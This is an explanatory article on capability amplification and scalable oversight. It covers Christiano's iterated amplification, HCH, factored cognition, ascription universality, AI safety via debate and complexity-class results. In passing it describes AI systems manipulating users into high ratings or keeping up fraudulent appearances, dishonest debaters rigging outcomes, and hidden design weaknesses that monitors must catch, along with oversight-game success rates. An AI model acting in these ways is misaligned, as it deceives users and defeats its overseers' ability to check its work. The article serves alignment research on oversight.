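# Whether people with AI assistants can amplify their own abilities without limit

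## The claim and why it was made

Capability amplification means building a stronger reasoner out of a weaker one by calling on the weaker one many times and adding time and tools. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend), set out the problem in 2016. His plans for it depend on the claim that at least some human experts, given assistants, time and external memory, could work their way up to solving any problem that a far more intelligent system could solve.

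The claim is that anyone above some threshold of general ability can eventually reach any level of ability if they keep getting help, and that some people are already above it. It doesn't imply that they would progress quickly or that everyone is above the threshold. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu reports that Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below the threshold and most humans who exceed some level of intelligence are above it. A troop of chimpanzees would presumably not discover calculus, even with unlimited paper and a billion years. The worry is that some subject is as far beyond humans as calculus is beyond chimpanzees.

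Assistants let the expert work on more of a problem than one person could handle, much as a chief executive gets more done through a company than alone. The assistants are no cleverer than the expert, so any gain has to come from their number and how the expert organises them. Time allows long chains of thought. Zhu argues that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones. If so, a reasoner who can manage each step only needs enough time to take them all. External memory keeps partial results after the person who wrote them down has moved on, and it can hold far more than anyone could remember. Zhu compares people who share such a memory to ants in a colony, because together they can carry out reasoning that none of them has to understand as a whole. By reading from and writing to the shared memory, they can also, in principle, carry out any program that a computer can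 run. Much of the dispute is about whether they could discover which program to run.

### Who can judge the work

The claim matters for AI because developers train a machine-learning system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards higher scores, so they need a way to produce those scores. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the score comes from. In a game of Go, a program can check who won. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or rate the system's attempt. The paper calls a third kind of task "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No one person can do these tasks alone or take in enough of the data to judge how well a machine does them.

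One could wait to see how the economy grew, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly. Developers tend instead to use something quick to measure that roughly tracks what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes this measure strongly enough may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Training the system to copy people avoids this problem but roughly limits it to what people can already do. Christiano wanted a training signal that improves on unaided human judgment while still coming from human judgment.

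In 2018 this was mostly a problem for the future. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat it as something to prepare for now. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. Their plan therefore uses both people and AI for oversight. If Christiano's claim is true, a person with enough trustworthy help could in principle always close the gap. If it is false, then past some point the supervisor can see that a system gets results but cannot follow why, and adding more helpers of the same kind won't change that.

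### One round, and then many

Christiano illustrates a single amplification step with a person who asks a question-answering system whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The system can't answer, so the person asks how to measure solubility and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Comparing the two amounts, the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

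The system could already produce both figures, but it could not come up with the step of looking them up and comparing them, which the person supplied. This is an easy case because the questions are obvious and each has a short answer that makes sense on its own. For the full claim to hold, the same method must also work where nobody yet knows the right questions and where a useful answer might fill a textbook.

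A person who has to ask three questions every time is slow. Iterated amplification is a training procedure that makes the gain permanent and then builds on it. Call the person H and the model X. A round goes like this:

1. H takes a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. H does this a fixed number of times and then writes an answer to the original question.
2. After many such questions, the developers train X to give H's final answers directly, with no H and no subquestions. This step is distillation: a fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a slow, amplified system.
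3. The improved X replaces the old one as H's assistant, and the next round begins.

At first X answers at random and can't help H, so X learns to copy the answers to easy questions that H can give alone. Once X can answer those, H can handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target, because H with several copies of X remains modestly better than X alone.

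In theory, the growth is fast. If H asks ten subquestions per question and distillation loses nothing, X reproduces the work of one person after one round. After two rounds it reproduces the work of a person with ten assistants, or eleven people, and after three rounds the work of 111. After ten rounds the number is about 1.1 billion, although H never does more than one person's share of the work on any question.

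All this assumes that H can divide the work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the assumption with an example from network security. A person asked to "defend a collection of servers and routers" can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The person must also be able to do the smallest jobs unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If the person can do both, these small judgments combine into a training signal for the large task.

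Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a slow search through possible moves improved on a neural network's first guess and the network then learned to predict the search's result. But the rules of Go determined who had won, and iterated amplification has no such external standard. What counts as a good answer depends only on how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, so nothing outside the loop will correct H for dividing problems badly. Christiano and colleagues got the loop to work on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of H, and they said explicitly that this gave no evidence about whether humans can divide interesting real-world tasks.

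### The endless tree

The procedure's best case is easier to argue about if we ignore the imperfections of training and imagine infinitely many rounds. Christiano described the result in 2016, and again in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Suppose a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. This arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

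The delegation can be pictured as a tree. Hugh looks at a mathematical conjecture, sees that three lemmas would settle it, and gives each lemma to a copy. The copy with the first lemma finds it too hard and passes on three smaller ones. Eventually some copies receive questions they can answer immediately, and the answers travel back up. Much of the work may be wasted, with thousands of copies in different branches proving the same lemma. Hugh must also delegate sensibly, because if he passes on every question unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies who do no work. And if questions can lead back to themselves, the definition may fit several different sets of answers, some of them bad. Christiano accepts this and says that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

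Iterated amplification approaches this tree. H alone is a tree with one level. Once X has learned to imitate H alone, H with copies of X is a tree with two levels, and each further round of perfect imitation adds another. Zhu warns against a common misreading, that the trained model must think like a tree. It learns only the answers and may reach them by some shortcut. HCH is a standard for what those answers should be. It is useful in the debate because it lets people set engineering problems aside. If even an endless tree of Hughs could not answer some question, more rounds of amplification with Hugh in charge would not answer it either.

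### What a ceiling would do

Amplification may stop helping at some level. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out reasoning of any complexity, or whether some reasoning works but remains beyond human understanding.

Other ways of training AI would not stop at that level just because amplification did. Suppose a developer has a computer search through a great many simple programs for one that labels pictures well, and the winner relies on a regularity nobody has noticed before. Its record on past pictures is a good reason to trust its labels on new ones. Christiano points out that an overseer can't simply ignore the regularity, because it probably reflects something true. The overseer has to be able to work out what it implies. Otherwise, the overseer lacks information about the pictures that the program uses, and could miss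 it if a more capable program used such an advantage against its users. A company that kept to amplification for safety's sake would also fall behind competitors that did not.

A ceiling in this sense is a limit on reasoning. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano grants that any team will fail at some problems, including some that individual people can solve, because it lacks the knowledge or expertise. Such failures alone don't refute his claim, as long as the team can learn what it needs from the world around it.

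Some people who want help with supervision don't need the full claim that abilities can be amplified without limit. Shah and colleagues plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several scales of AI development and leave more powerful systems for later work, so a limit comfortably above the next few generations of AI would be enough for them. Christiano wanted a method that keeps working however capable the systems become, so any limit is a serious problem for him.

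### Reach, cost and honesty

Arguments about amplification tend to conflate three questions: whether a team could reach an answer at all, what resources that would take, and whether the team would still be honestly serving the person who asked. Answering one settles very little about the others.

Zhu argues that a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years. Zhu assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ from 180 to 120 makes progress 100 times slower, which gives 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years. Zhu's point is that people have poor intuitions about what two billion years of thinking could do, which is fair. But the conclusion depends on the assumed slowdown. If the same pattern continued far enough below 120, chimpanzees would eventually prove the theorem too, which Christiano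 himself doesn't believe. The pattern must therefore break down somewhere, and the illustration gives no reason why that should happen below 120 rather than above it. Humans have also already proved the theorem, so the example is weak evidence about problems that no human could solve.

The claim allows for two billion years of labour, but Christiano has also guessed what a smaller amount could achieve. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten subquestions. Christiano thought it was in the right range to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to large stored documents. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree uses about 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years of labour. Nobody would pay for that directly.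 The hope is that distillation makes it unnecessary, because each round adds only one new level of the tree and the model has already learned the rest. It remains an open question whether a model of affordable size can be trained to match the tree's answers. Christiano and colleagues accept that dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, which is one reason they don't require the model to reach its answers the way the tree does.

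Honesty is a separate worry, because well-meaning members can still go wrong as a group. Zhu imagines an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One set of assistants proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal. Another set, which never learns what the views were for, raises the number by counting every view three times. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes failures that happen by chance from failures that someone can cause. If one copy of an assistant in a million fails on a given day, the other copies can outvote it, but an argument that persuades one copy to turn against the project will also persuade ten identical copies.

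His remedy is to break questions into pieces so small that no single piece could contain such an argument. But people who see only tiny pieces lose some of their abilities, and Christiano asks whether enough of these limited workers could still form groups of any level of intelligence, or whether they would "get stuck". This precaution, taken for the sake of honesty, may therefore limit what the groups can do, and showing that unrestricted teams can reach some answer would not show that the safer, restricted teams can.

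Laboratories are still working on how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided, a problem usually called scalable oversight. Shah and colleagues make scalable oversight part of their first line of defence against systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the field has been largely theoretical so far but may not stay so for much longer, as models may come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading laboratory had been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production as of October 2026. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), from the same month, lists which tasks people can usefully divide as an unsolved question.

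## Four precise versions of the claim

The claim that a person with enough help could solve any problem doesn't specify what counts as help or how much each helper has to understand. Researchers have made it precise in at least four ways. The loosest version gives a single expert unlimited time. The most demanding requires a team to know everything that a program of limited size could reasonably be said to know. Some of these versions can be true while others are false, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

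### One expert with unlimited time

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's training plan, states the claim with no limit on the expert's time or memory. Without those limits, the expert hardly needs assistants, because an expert who could give ten questions to ten equally able people could also answer them one after another and write down the results. In its loosest form, then, the claim is about one person with notes, tools and no deadline, who can spend forty years learning a subject before starting on the problem if necessary.

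Taken literally, this claim is trivially true of some problems. A computer can check a fully written-out mathematical proof step by step, so a clerk who tried every possible string of symbols would eventually find any proof that exists. The clerk would need no insight, but the search would probably take far longer than the universe will last. The dispute is about problems such as economic policy, where answers can't be checked mechanically.

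Evidence for this version comes from cases where someone works out, by slow and ordinary steps, an idea that had seemed beyond people. Failure is much weaker evidence against it, because a person who has made no progress in thirty years might still make some later. The strongest evidence against it would be a system whose solutions keep working even though the best experts, after decades of studying every step, still can't see why, but a defender could argue that they need more time.

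### Chains of amplified policies

Christiano's 2016 definition replaces "eventually" with a series of short steps. It is about policies. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input, so a question-answering system is a policy, and so is a person who thinks for a fixed time. The definition uses three pieces of notation:

- 𝒜 is the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, for example everything that a ten-layer neural network can compute.
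- A ⪰ B means that we would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise in practice.
- A⁺ is the amplification of A, meaning what a person can build in a limited time out of many copies of A and any other tools. Christiano suggests allowing one day for A⁺ when A itself takes one second.

A policy C is reachable from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜, A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ = C, in which each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before it (Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁). The chain can start from the trivial policy that never outputs anything, because its amplification is what the person can do alone in a day. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from that policy.

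Every link has to belong to 𝒜 because A⁺ is too slow to serve as an assistant in the next round. Distillation has to replace it with a fast policy. The definition requires only that a suitable fast policy exist, and finding it may be difficult. The best choice might be a policy that is worse on its own but makes a better assistant.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower group 𝓛 and a higher group 𝓗 such that no policy in 𝓛, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. If some policy is unreachable, we can construct an obstruction by letting 𝓛 contain the starting policy and everything reachable from it, and 𝓗 contain the rest. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 could match one in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable and so would belong to 𝓛. Christiano therefore wanted researchers to look both for better amplification methods and for arguments that some division of 𝒜 obstructs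 every method.

He gives one obstruction that he can prove. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every finite string of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, at one bit per second, and hear the answer. Let each round of amplification last N seconds.

Suppose N = 3 and a machine has learned the value of f for all 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings of one to three bits. The person spends three seconds with many copies of this machine. The person can hear at most three bits in that time, so any value they supply is one of the 14 the machine already has. A new machine trained on the results still has no information about f for the four-bit string 1011 and can only guess. A thousand more rounds would not change this, because each also lasts three seconds. With a limit of one day, the same problem arises for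 strings of 86,401 bits.

The person already knew the value for 1011 and needed only one more second to give it. The single expert without a deadline succeeds here, but the chain fails no matter how long it is.

Whether such an obstruction matters depends on what f contains. If f is only noise, other random bits would work just as well. Christiano is not very worried about f containing details of the person's values, because a policy without them could still learn that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control of their machines, and could learn the details later. The worst case is that f contains information about how to make accurate predictions or act effectively, because a policy without it might lose out to one that had it.

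Real skills have more structure than a random function, and written notes can often capture some of that structure. Christiano thinks the most interesting candidate for a real obstruction is a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand in the time allowed, such as general relativity for someone who has never studied calculus.

He suggested testing reachability with people who each think for an hour. The test would support this version if a group of them could do what none of them could do alone, and if groups made up of such groups did better still. It would count against this version if further rounds stopped helping while a better policy was known to exist in 𝒜, but that might only mean that the group was badly organised. The argument about f is stronger because it covers every way of organising the N seconds.

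### Ten minutes at a time

Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to gather evidence on Christiano's assumptions. Its Factored Cognition Hypothesis is that any cognitive task divides recursively into self-contained, interpretable subtasks that a person can solve in ten minutes. "Recursively" means workers may divide their own subtasks further. A subtask is self-contained if a worker can do it without knowing about the rest of the project, and interpretable if a person can understand both the question and the answer.

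The ten-minute limit stays the same however hard the original task is. A harder task may use more workers, but nobody can work longer or spend years learning the subject. Workers have only what they already knew and what they can read in ten minutes, so the team has to manage without any member becoming an expert on the problem.

*Progress and preservation in IDA* names two conditions the division must meet. Progress means that every division makes the question easier and that repeated division eventually produces questions a person can answer directly. The second requirement is needed because the gains can shrink. If the hardest remaining piece takes 20 hours, then 15, then 12.5, then 11.25, and the gains keep halving, the hardest piece always takes more than ten hours.

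Preservation means that dividing questions and combining answers changes the meaning by no more than a bounded amount, both at each step and over the whole process. Small errors add up, so if each handover keeps the meaning intact 99 times in 100, and failures are independent, a chain of 100 handovers keeps it intact only about 37 times in 100. In practice, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, division causes new failures when subtasks are under-specified or lose their context.

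Some skills may not divide into smaller tasks at all. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the example of translation. Someone who has learned to translate between English and French from many examples may be able to translate a new sentence without being able to explain how. Ten minutes is enough to translate one sentence, so the example does not refute Ought's hypothesis as stated. But it is a serious problem for stricter versions, in which nobody is allowed to see a whole sentence.

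Christiano proposes a stricter version of this kind in *Universality and security amplification*, to protect workers from harmful arguments. His "impoverished overseer" can respond only to the billion most common questions. In French translation, for example, the team does worse as people hand over smaller pieces, until it knows no French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss as long as the team can make good use of outside help.

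If such limited workers could still form arbitrarily intelligent groups, their answers would be what he calls a "core" for reasoning. Someone could store the answers in a giant table and produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by looking things up in it often enough. If human abilities have no limit, a very large core certainly exists, covering every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. He thinks finding a small one would take a better understanding of intelligence. Assuming that amplification works well, he gave about even odds that it would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

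Ought's version is the easiest of the four to test. It gains support when strangers working ten minutes each do as well as someone who spent days on the whole task, especially if experience had seemed essential. Because the hypothesis covers any cognitive task, it would be refuted by a single task that one person can do in an afternoon and no arrangement of ten-minute workers can do as well. Researchers would first have to show that the failure came from the task itself and not from the way they divided it.

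### Knowing what a program knows

A supervisor needs correct answers to the questions they think of, but also needs to know what a system has detected and not reported, such as a flaw in its own proposal. Christiano tried to define this kind of knowledge, which he called ascription universality, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He calls the definition preliminary.

The first step is to define what a reasoner believes. If the reasoner is a team of people who answer questions honestly, Christiano's method is to ask them. An arbitrary program may not answer questions, so he considers every reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from what it does. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply that it thinks a pawn is worth three tempi, or three moves' worth of time. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite,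 we can say that it knows the number is prime.

A reasonable method must not do the difficult reasoning itself. A program that outputs "prime" for every number is also right about 113,327, but it never tests the number. Christiano has no exact rule for telling such cases apart and calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that a person knows the answer to a question if they have a fast method for some type of question and recognise that this question is of that type. For example, people generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but they can easily tell that 432,150 is composite because it ends in 0. The program that always outputs "prime" has no such method, so by this test it does not count as knowing anything about primes.

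The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. It would be too strict to require the better-informed reasoner to be closer to the truth on every question. A forecaster who learns that the air pressure has dropped will raise the chance of rain, and on some days it will stay dry. The forecaster is better informed than before and further from the truth. Christiano instead asks whom an observer would trust. The first reasoner dominates the second, from the observer's point of view, if

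E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every suitable X and Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- E is the observer's expectation, or best estimate.
- E₁ and E₂ are the estimates of the first and second reasoners. E₁[X] is the first reasoner's estimate of X.
- X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that equals 1 if a bridge design is safe and 0 if it isn't.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about what the two reasoners believe. The vertical bar means "given".

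The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, after learning Φ, expects the first reasoner's estimate to be. Suppose the observer learns that a team of people gives the bridge a 0.7 chance of being safe and a program gives it 0.2. The right side is then 0.7, so the left side must also be 0.7. If the program's figure would move the observer to 0.6, the observer thinks the program's figure reflects something the team missed, and the team does not dominate the program. The equation has to hold for every piece of information about the two reasoners, so no report of the program's beliefs, however detailed, may move the observer away from the team's answer.

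Φ must be simple to define and, roughly speaking, possible to confirm with a finite number of sufficiently precise estimates. This restriction is meant to prevent paradoxes when X depends on what the reasoners themselves believe. Christiano is unsure whether he has found exactly the right condition.

No fixed team could dominate every program, because a bigger program with more sophisticated beliefs is always possible. Christiano therefore gives the team resources that grow with the program it faces. For a program C, A[C] is the version of the team that faces C. Ideally, A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown. The family of teams is ascription universal if, for every program C, A[C] dominates the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C.

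In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and Christiano assumes perfect optimisation. The system might be a debate in which two experts argue as well as possible for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. In the practical case, A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, for example, the debaters might see the network's internal workings throughout. Christiano doesn't expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He also thought none of the practical systems he listed would plausibly be universal without additional ideas.

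Under this definition, a team can pass only if it knows everything the observer knows. Suppose X is a random number that the observer has just thought of. The team can't know it, so the observer won't adopt the team's estimate, and the team fails for a reason unrelated to the program. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his own perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does.

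A reader suggested requiring only that, once the observer has heard the first reasoner's estimate of X, no further information about the two reasoners should change the observer's mind. Christiano replied with a counterexample showing that this condition also fails. Suppose both reasoners know the numbers in two envelopes, but only the observer knows which envelope's number is X. If the numbers are 0 and 1, the first reasoner's estimate of X is 0.5. The observer can still learn X exactly by hearing what the second reasoner believes is in the right envelope, although the second reasoner knows nothing that the first does not.

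This dependence on the observer also complicates the safety precaution of showing people only small pieces. A team restricted this way loses some of what its members know, so it can't be universal from the perspective of someone who still knows those things. One would have to judge it from a less informed perspective and then argue that this perspective is good enough. Christiano considers the dependence a defect that a better definition would remove.

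Still, he thinks a subjective guarantee is worth having. If a program recommends a computer design with a hidden weakness that would let an attacker take over, a team that dominates the program also knows about the weakness. The program may succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the team had good reason to reject, but the observer has no reason to expect that luck.

The equation suggests an experiment in which a team studies a question with full access to a program and records its answer, and an observer then sees what the program concluded. If the observer's estimate regularly moves towards the program's and becomes more accurate by doing so, the team has missed something. If the estimate doesn't move across many programs, including ones whose methods nobody had understood in advance, that is evidence for universality. No finite set of trials could cover every program, and the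 hardest cases may be programs that work for reasons no human would think of.

### Which versions imply which

The Factored Cognition Hypothesis implies the one-expert version, because an expert with no deadline can do all the ten-minute jobs one after another and record the answers. The hypothesis also implies reachability, provided that 𝒜 contains a fast enough imitation of each level of the tree. If one level is too complicated for any policy in 𝒜 to imitate, the process stops there, even though the people could have continued.

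Reachability implies a limited form of the one-expert version. Christiano observes that one can unwind repeated amplification into a simple, though exponentially long, procedure that uses only the person and their tools. An expert with unlimited time could carry it out alone, as long as replacing each fast policy in the chain with the slower, better process behind it does no harm. The limited form covers only problems that policies in 𝒜 can solve, whereas the original claim covers any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

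If HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is ascription universal, then an observer should expect it to answer any question at least as well as a program that has worked out the answer. An expert with unlimited time could do the work of the tree, so the observer should also believe the one-expert version of the claim, though the observer could be wrong. If idealised debate is ascription universal but HCH is not, we can't conclude anything about an expert working alone, because the judge in a debate has the help of experts who argue perfectly.

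The implications do not run the other way, as these cases show:

| What holds | What fails | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Reachability | The expert knows a random function, and some inputs are too long for one session |
| One expert | Factored cognition | The task needs a skill that takes years to learn and that nobody can write down |
| Reachability | Factored cognition | Someone must hold an idea in mind that takes a day to absorb |
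| Factored cognition | Ascription universality | A team finds the same answers as a program but needs a billion times the resources |
| Ascription universality | One expert | The observer trusts the team and is mistaken |

The fourth row is the most important for supervision. A team that could find a program's hidden flaw after a million years of work would satisfy Ought's hypothesis, but it couldn't check a program in time for someone to use it next week.

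### Some experts or any person

Cotra's claim is about "at least some human experts", which is much weaker than a claim about every person. A single person who gets stuck forever would refute the claim about everyone, but Cotra's claim is false only if every expert gets stuck. The weaker claim is still enough for iterated amplification, which in principle needs only one suitable person, because developers choose whose judgments the assistants learn to reproduce.

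The physicist David Deutsch defends the stronger claim in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that appears in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He argues that computers can supply whatever speed and memory people lack, as pencil and paper did before them. If people lacked something else that no such aid could provide, part of the world would have no explanation, and he compares believing that to believing in the supernatural.

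The second step seems too quick, because something could have a natural explanation that a human brain still couldn't use. A writer replying to Deutsch's passage makes a related point about the first step. With an endless notebook and endless time, a person could calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. The writer adds that being able to carry out every step is different from fitting the result into a picture of the world. Another reader objects that Deutsch was not equating understanding with computing. That is true of the passage, but Deutsch then needs a separate reason to think that human understanding has no limit.

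Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, separates two questions that Deutsch answers together: whether any level of ability allows improvement without limit, and whether humans have reached that level. Computers offer a model of such a level, because once a machine can run any program, a better machine differs from it only in speed and memory. If reasoning has a similar threshold, which nobody has proved, everyone above it can eventually learn the same things, while those below it improve with help only up to a ceiling.

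Hall thinks that the average person may be just below the threshold while some individuals, or science as a whole, are above it. His main evidence is that science shows no sign of an upper limit on what it can learn. This is reasonable evidence that any limit is above what science has learned so far, but weaker evidence that there is no limit, since people might not notice questions they are unable to think of.

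Hall's explanation of why science succeeds also raises a problem for HCH. He argues that individuals become set in their ways, while a community contains people with different biases, some of which happen to suit the problem. The tree in HCH consists of copies of one person, who would all share the same blind spots. The success of science is therefore better evidence for mixed teams than for copies.

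The threshold might also depend on the task. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses a threshold for people who judge debates between AI systems. A good judge could follow arguments they would never have thought of, and could correct a bias once someone pointed it out. A poor judge would reward whichever debater played to the bias. Debate would then make good judges better and poor judges worse, with a threshold in between. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and don't claim to know which side of the threshold people are on. They warn that the middle region could be very large, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

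They hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals. Those forecasters kept their advantage for years and improved with practice and teamwork. If judging works the same way, the "some experts" version could be true even if most people are poor judges.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found a pattern of this kind in AI systems. In their model, a system's skill at overseeing another rises with its general ability between a lower plateau, where the system is too weak at the task for a little more ability to help, and an upper plateau, where it has already mastered the task. They then studied chains in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

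They measured the difference in general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about 9%. They estimated that with a 400-point gap between the starting overseer and the system it had to oversee, the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These games pit the overseer against an opponent, so they test honesty as well as how far abilities can be extended. The same gap in general ability led to very different results in different games, so the results don't support a single threshold above which oversight succeeds at everything.

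## Mathematical results on what teams of limited reasoners can compute

Mathematicians understand one threshold of the kind Hall had in mind, which concerns following instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed how a human clerk calculates with pencil and paper. The clerk looks at a few symbols at a time, writes or erases a symbol according to a rule, and moves to a nearby part of the page. Turing described a simple machine that does only these things, and showed that with unlimited paper and the right instructions it can run any program that any other such machine can run. A patient clerk can do whatever the machine does, and so can run any of these programs too.

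Turing also imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note contains everything the next step requires, so a different person could do each step. People taking turns of a minute each could therefore carry out any calculation, even if none of them knew what it was for.

This proves less about amplification than it seems to, because running a program is much easier than finding one. A reader gives an example in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a post that compares methods of supervising AI by the problems they could solve in theory. The example is a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem. A clerk in 1900 could easily have carried out the program's instructions, but nobody then could have written them.

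Running a program doesn't require understanding it either, as the Ackermann function example showed. If a neural network recommended an unsafe bridge, a clerk who worked through its calculations by hand would reach the same recommendation without learning anything about whether the bridge would stand.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that human judgment and the workings of an AI system are both computations. Computer scientists commonly assume that any computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the number of steps rises to at most a fixed power of the original number, such as its square or cube. If so, every AI computation has a version made of steps that people can judge. But if the power is three, a million-step computation becomes one of a million million million steps, which may be too long even for the AI to write out.

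### Deciding a formula with a tree of people

The steps in Turing's relay happen one after another, whereas a tree lets many people work at once. Quantified formulas show how a tree of people can settle a question that none of them has thought through. A quantified formula is a claim about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "there is" or "for every", such as "there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y)".

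The person at the top asks one helper to settle the rest of the formula with x true, and another to settle it with x false. Each helper does the same with y. The four people at the bottom now have a value for each variable and only need to check one line of simple logic:

| x | y | x or y | x or not y | Do both hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | true | true | yes |
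| false | true | true | false | no |
| false | false | false | true | no |

The answers then go back up. The helper with x true needs a yes for both values of y, gets both, and reports yes. The helper with x false gets two noes and reports no. The person at the top needs only one x that works, so they conclude that the formula is true. The whole process uses seven people.

With n variables, the tree has n handovers from top to bottom, 2ⁿ people at the bottom and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people in all. A formula with 40 variables needs 40 handovers and about 1.1 trillion people at the bottom, each of whom reads only the formula and a list of 40 values. One person could also do all the work by exploring one branch at a time and reusing the same sheet of paper.

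This makes the tree a good model of a large class of problems called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Polynomial" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists can turn any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula of polynomial length, so a tree of people who can each do a little logic could solve every problem in the class. One such problem is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

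### What debate and HCH could reach

Nobody can employ a trillion people, so the method is practical only if a judge can trust the tree's answer after seeing a small part of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two experts pick out a single path through the tree. In the example, Alice claims the formula is true and chooses a value for x. Bob disputes the claim and chooses a value for y. The judge then checks one row of the table. If Alice makes x true, Bob loses whichever value he chooses. If the formula were false, Bob would have a winning reply to either value of x. With 40 variables, the judge would still check only one row out of 1.1 trillion.

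The same method works for counting. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2⁶⁴ and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob identifies a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until the dispute is about a single number. After 64 rounds, the judge tests whether that number is prime, and doesn't have to check the rest of the roughly 18 billion billion numbers in the range.

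Irving and colleagues showed that longer debates can settle harder problems. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, which a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. If an expert proposes an answer for the judge to check, the two can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further reply lets the judge settle harder problems, and a polynomial number of replies is enough for any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

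The theorem assumes a judge who works in polynomial time and never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also found a problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome as a whole is extremely unlikely.

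In theory, HCH, the endless tree of copies, can solve still harder problems. Hubinger assumes that the person H can reliably solve any problem in P, that H can consult the model during training, and that training produces a model of unlimited ability that fits its training target perfectly. A method "accesses" a class if, for each problem in the class, H has some strategy that makes every such model answer correctly.

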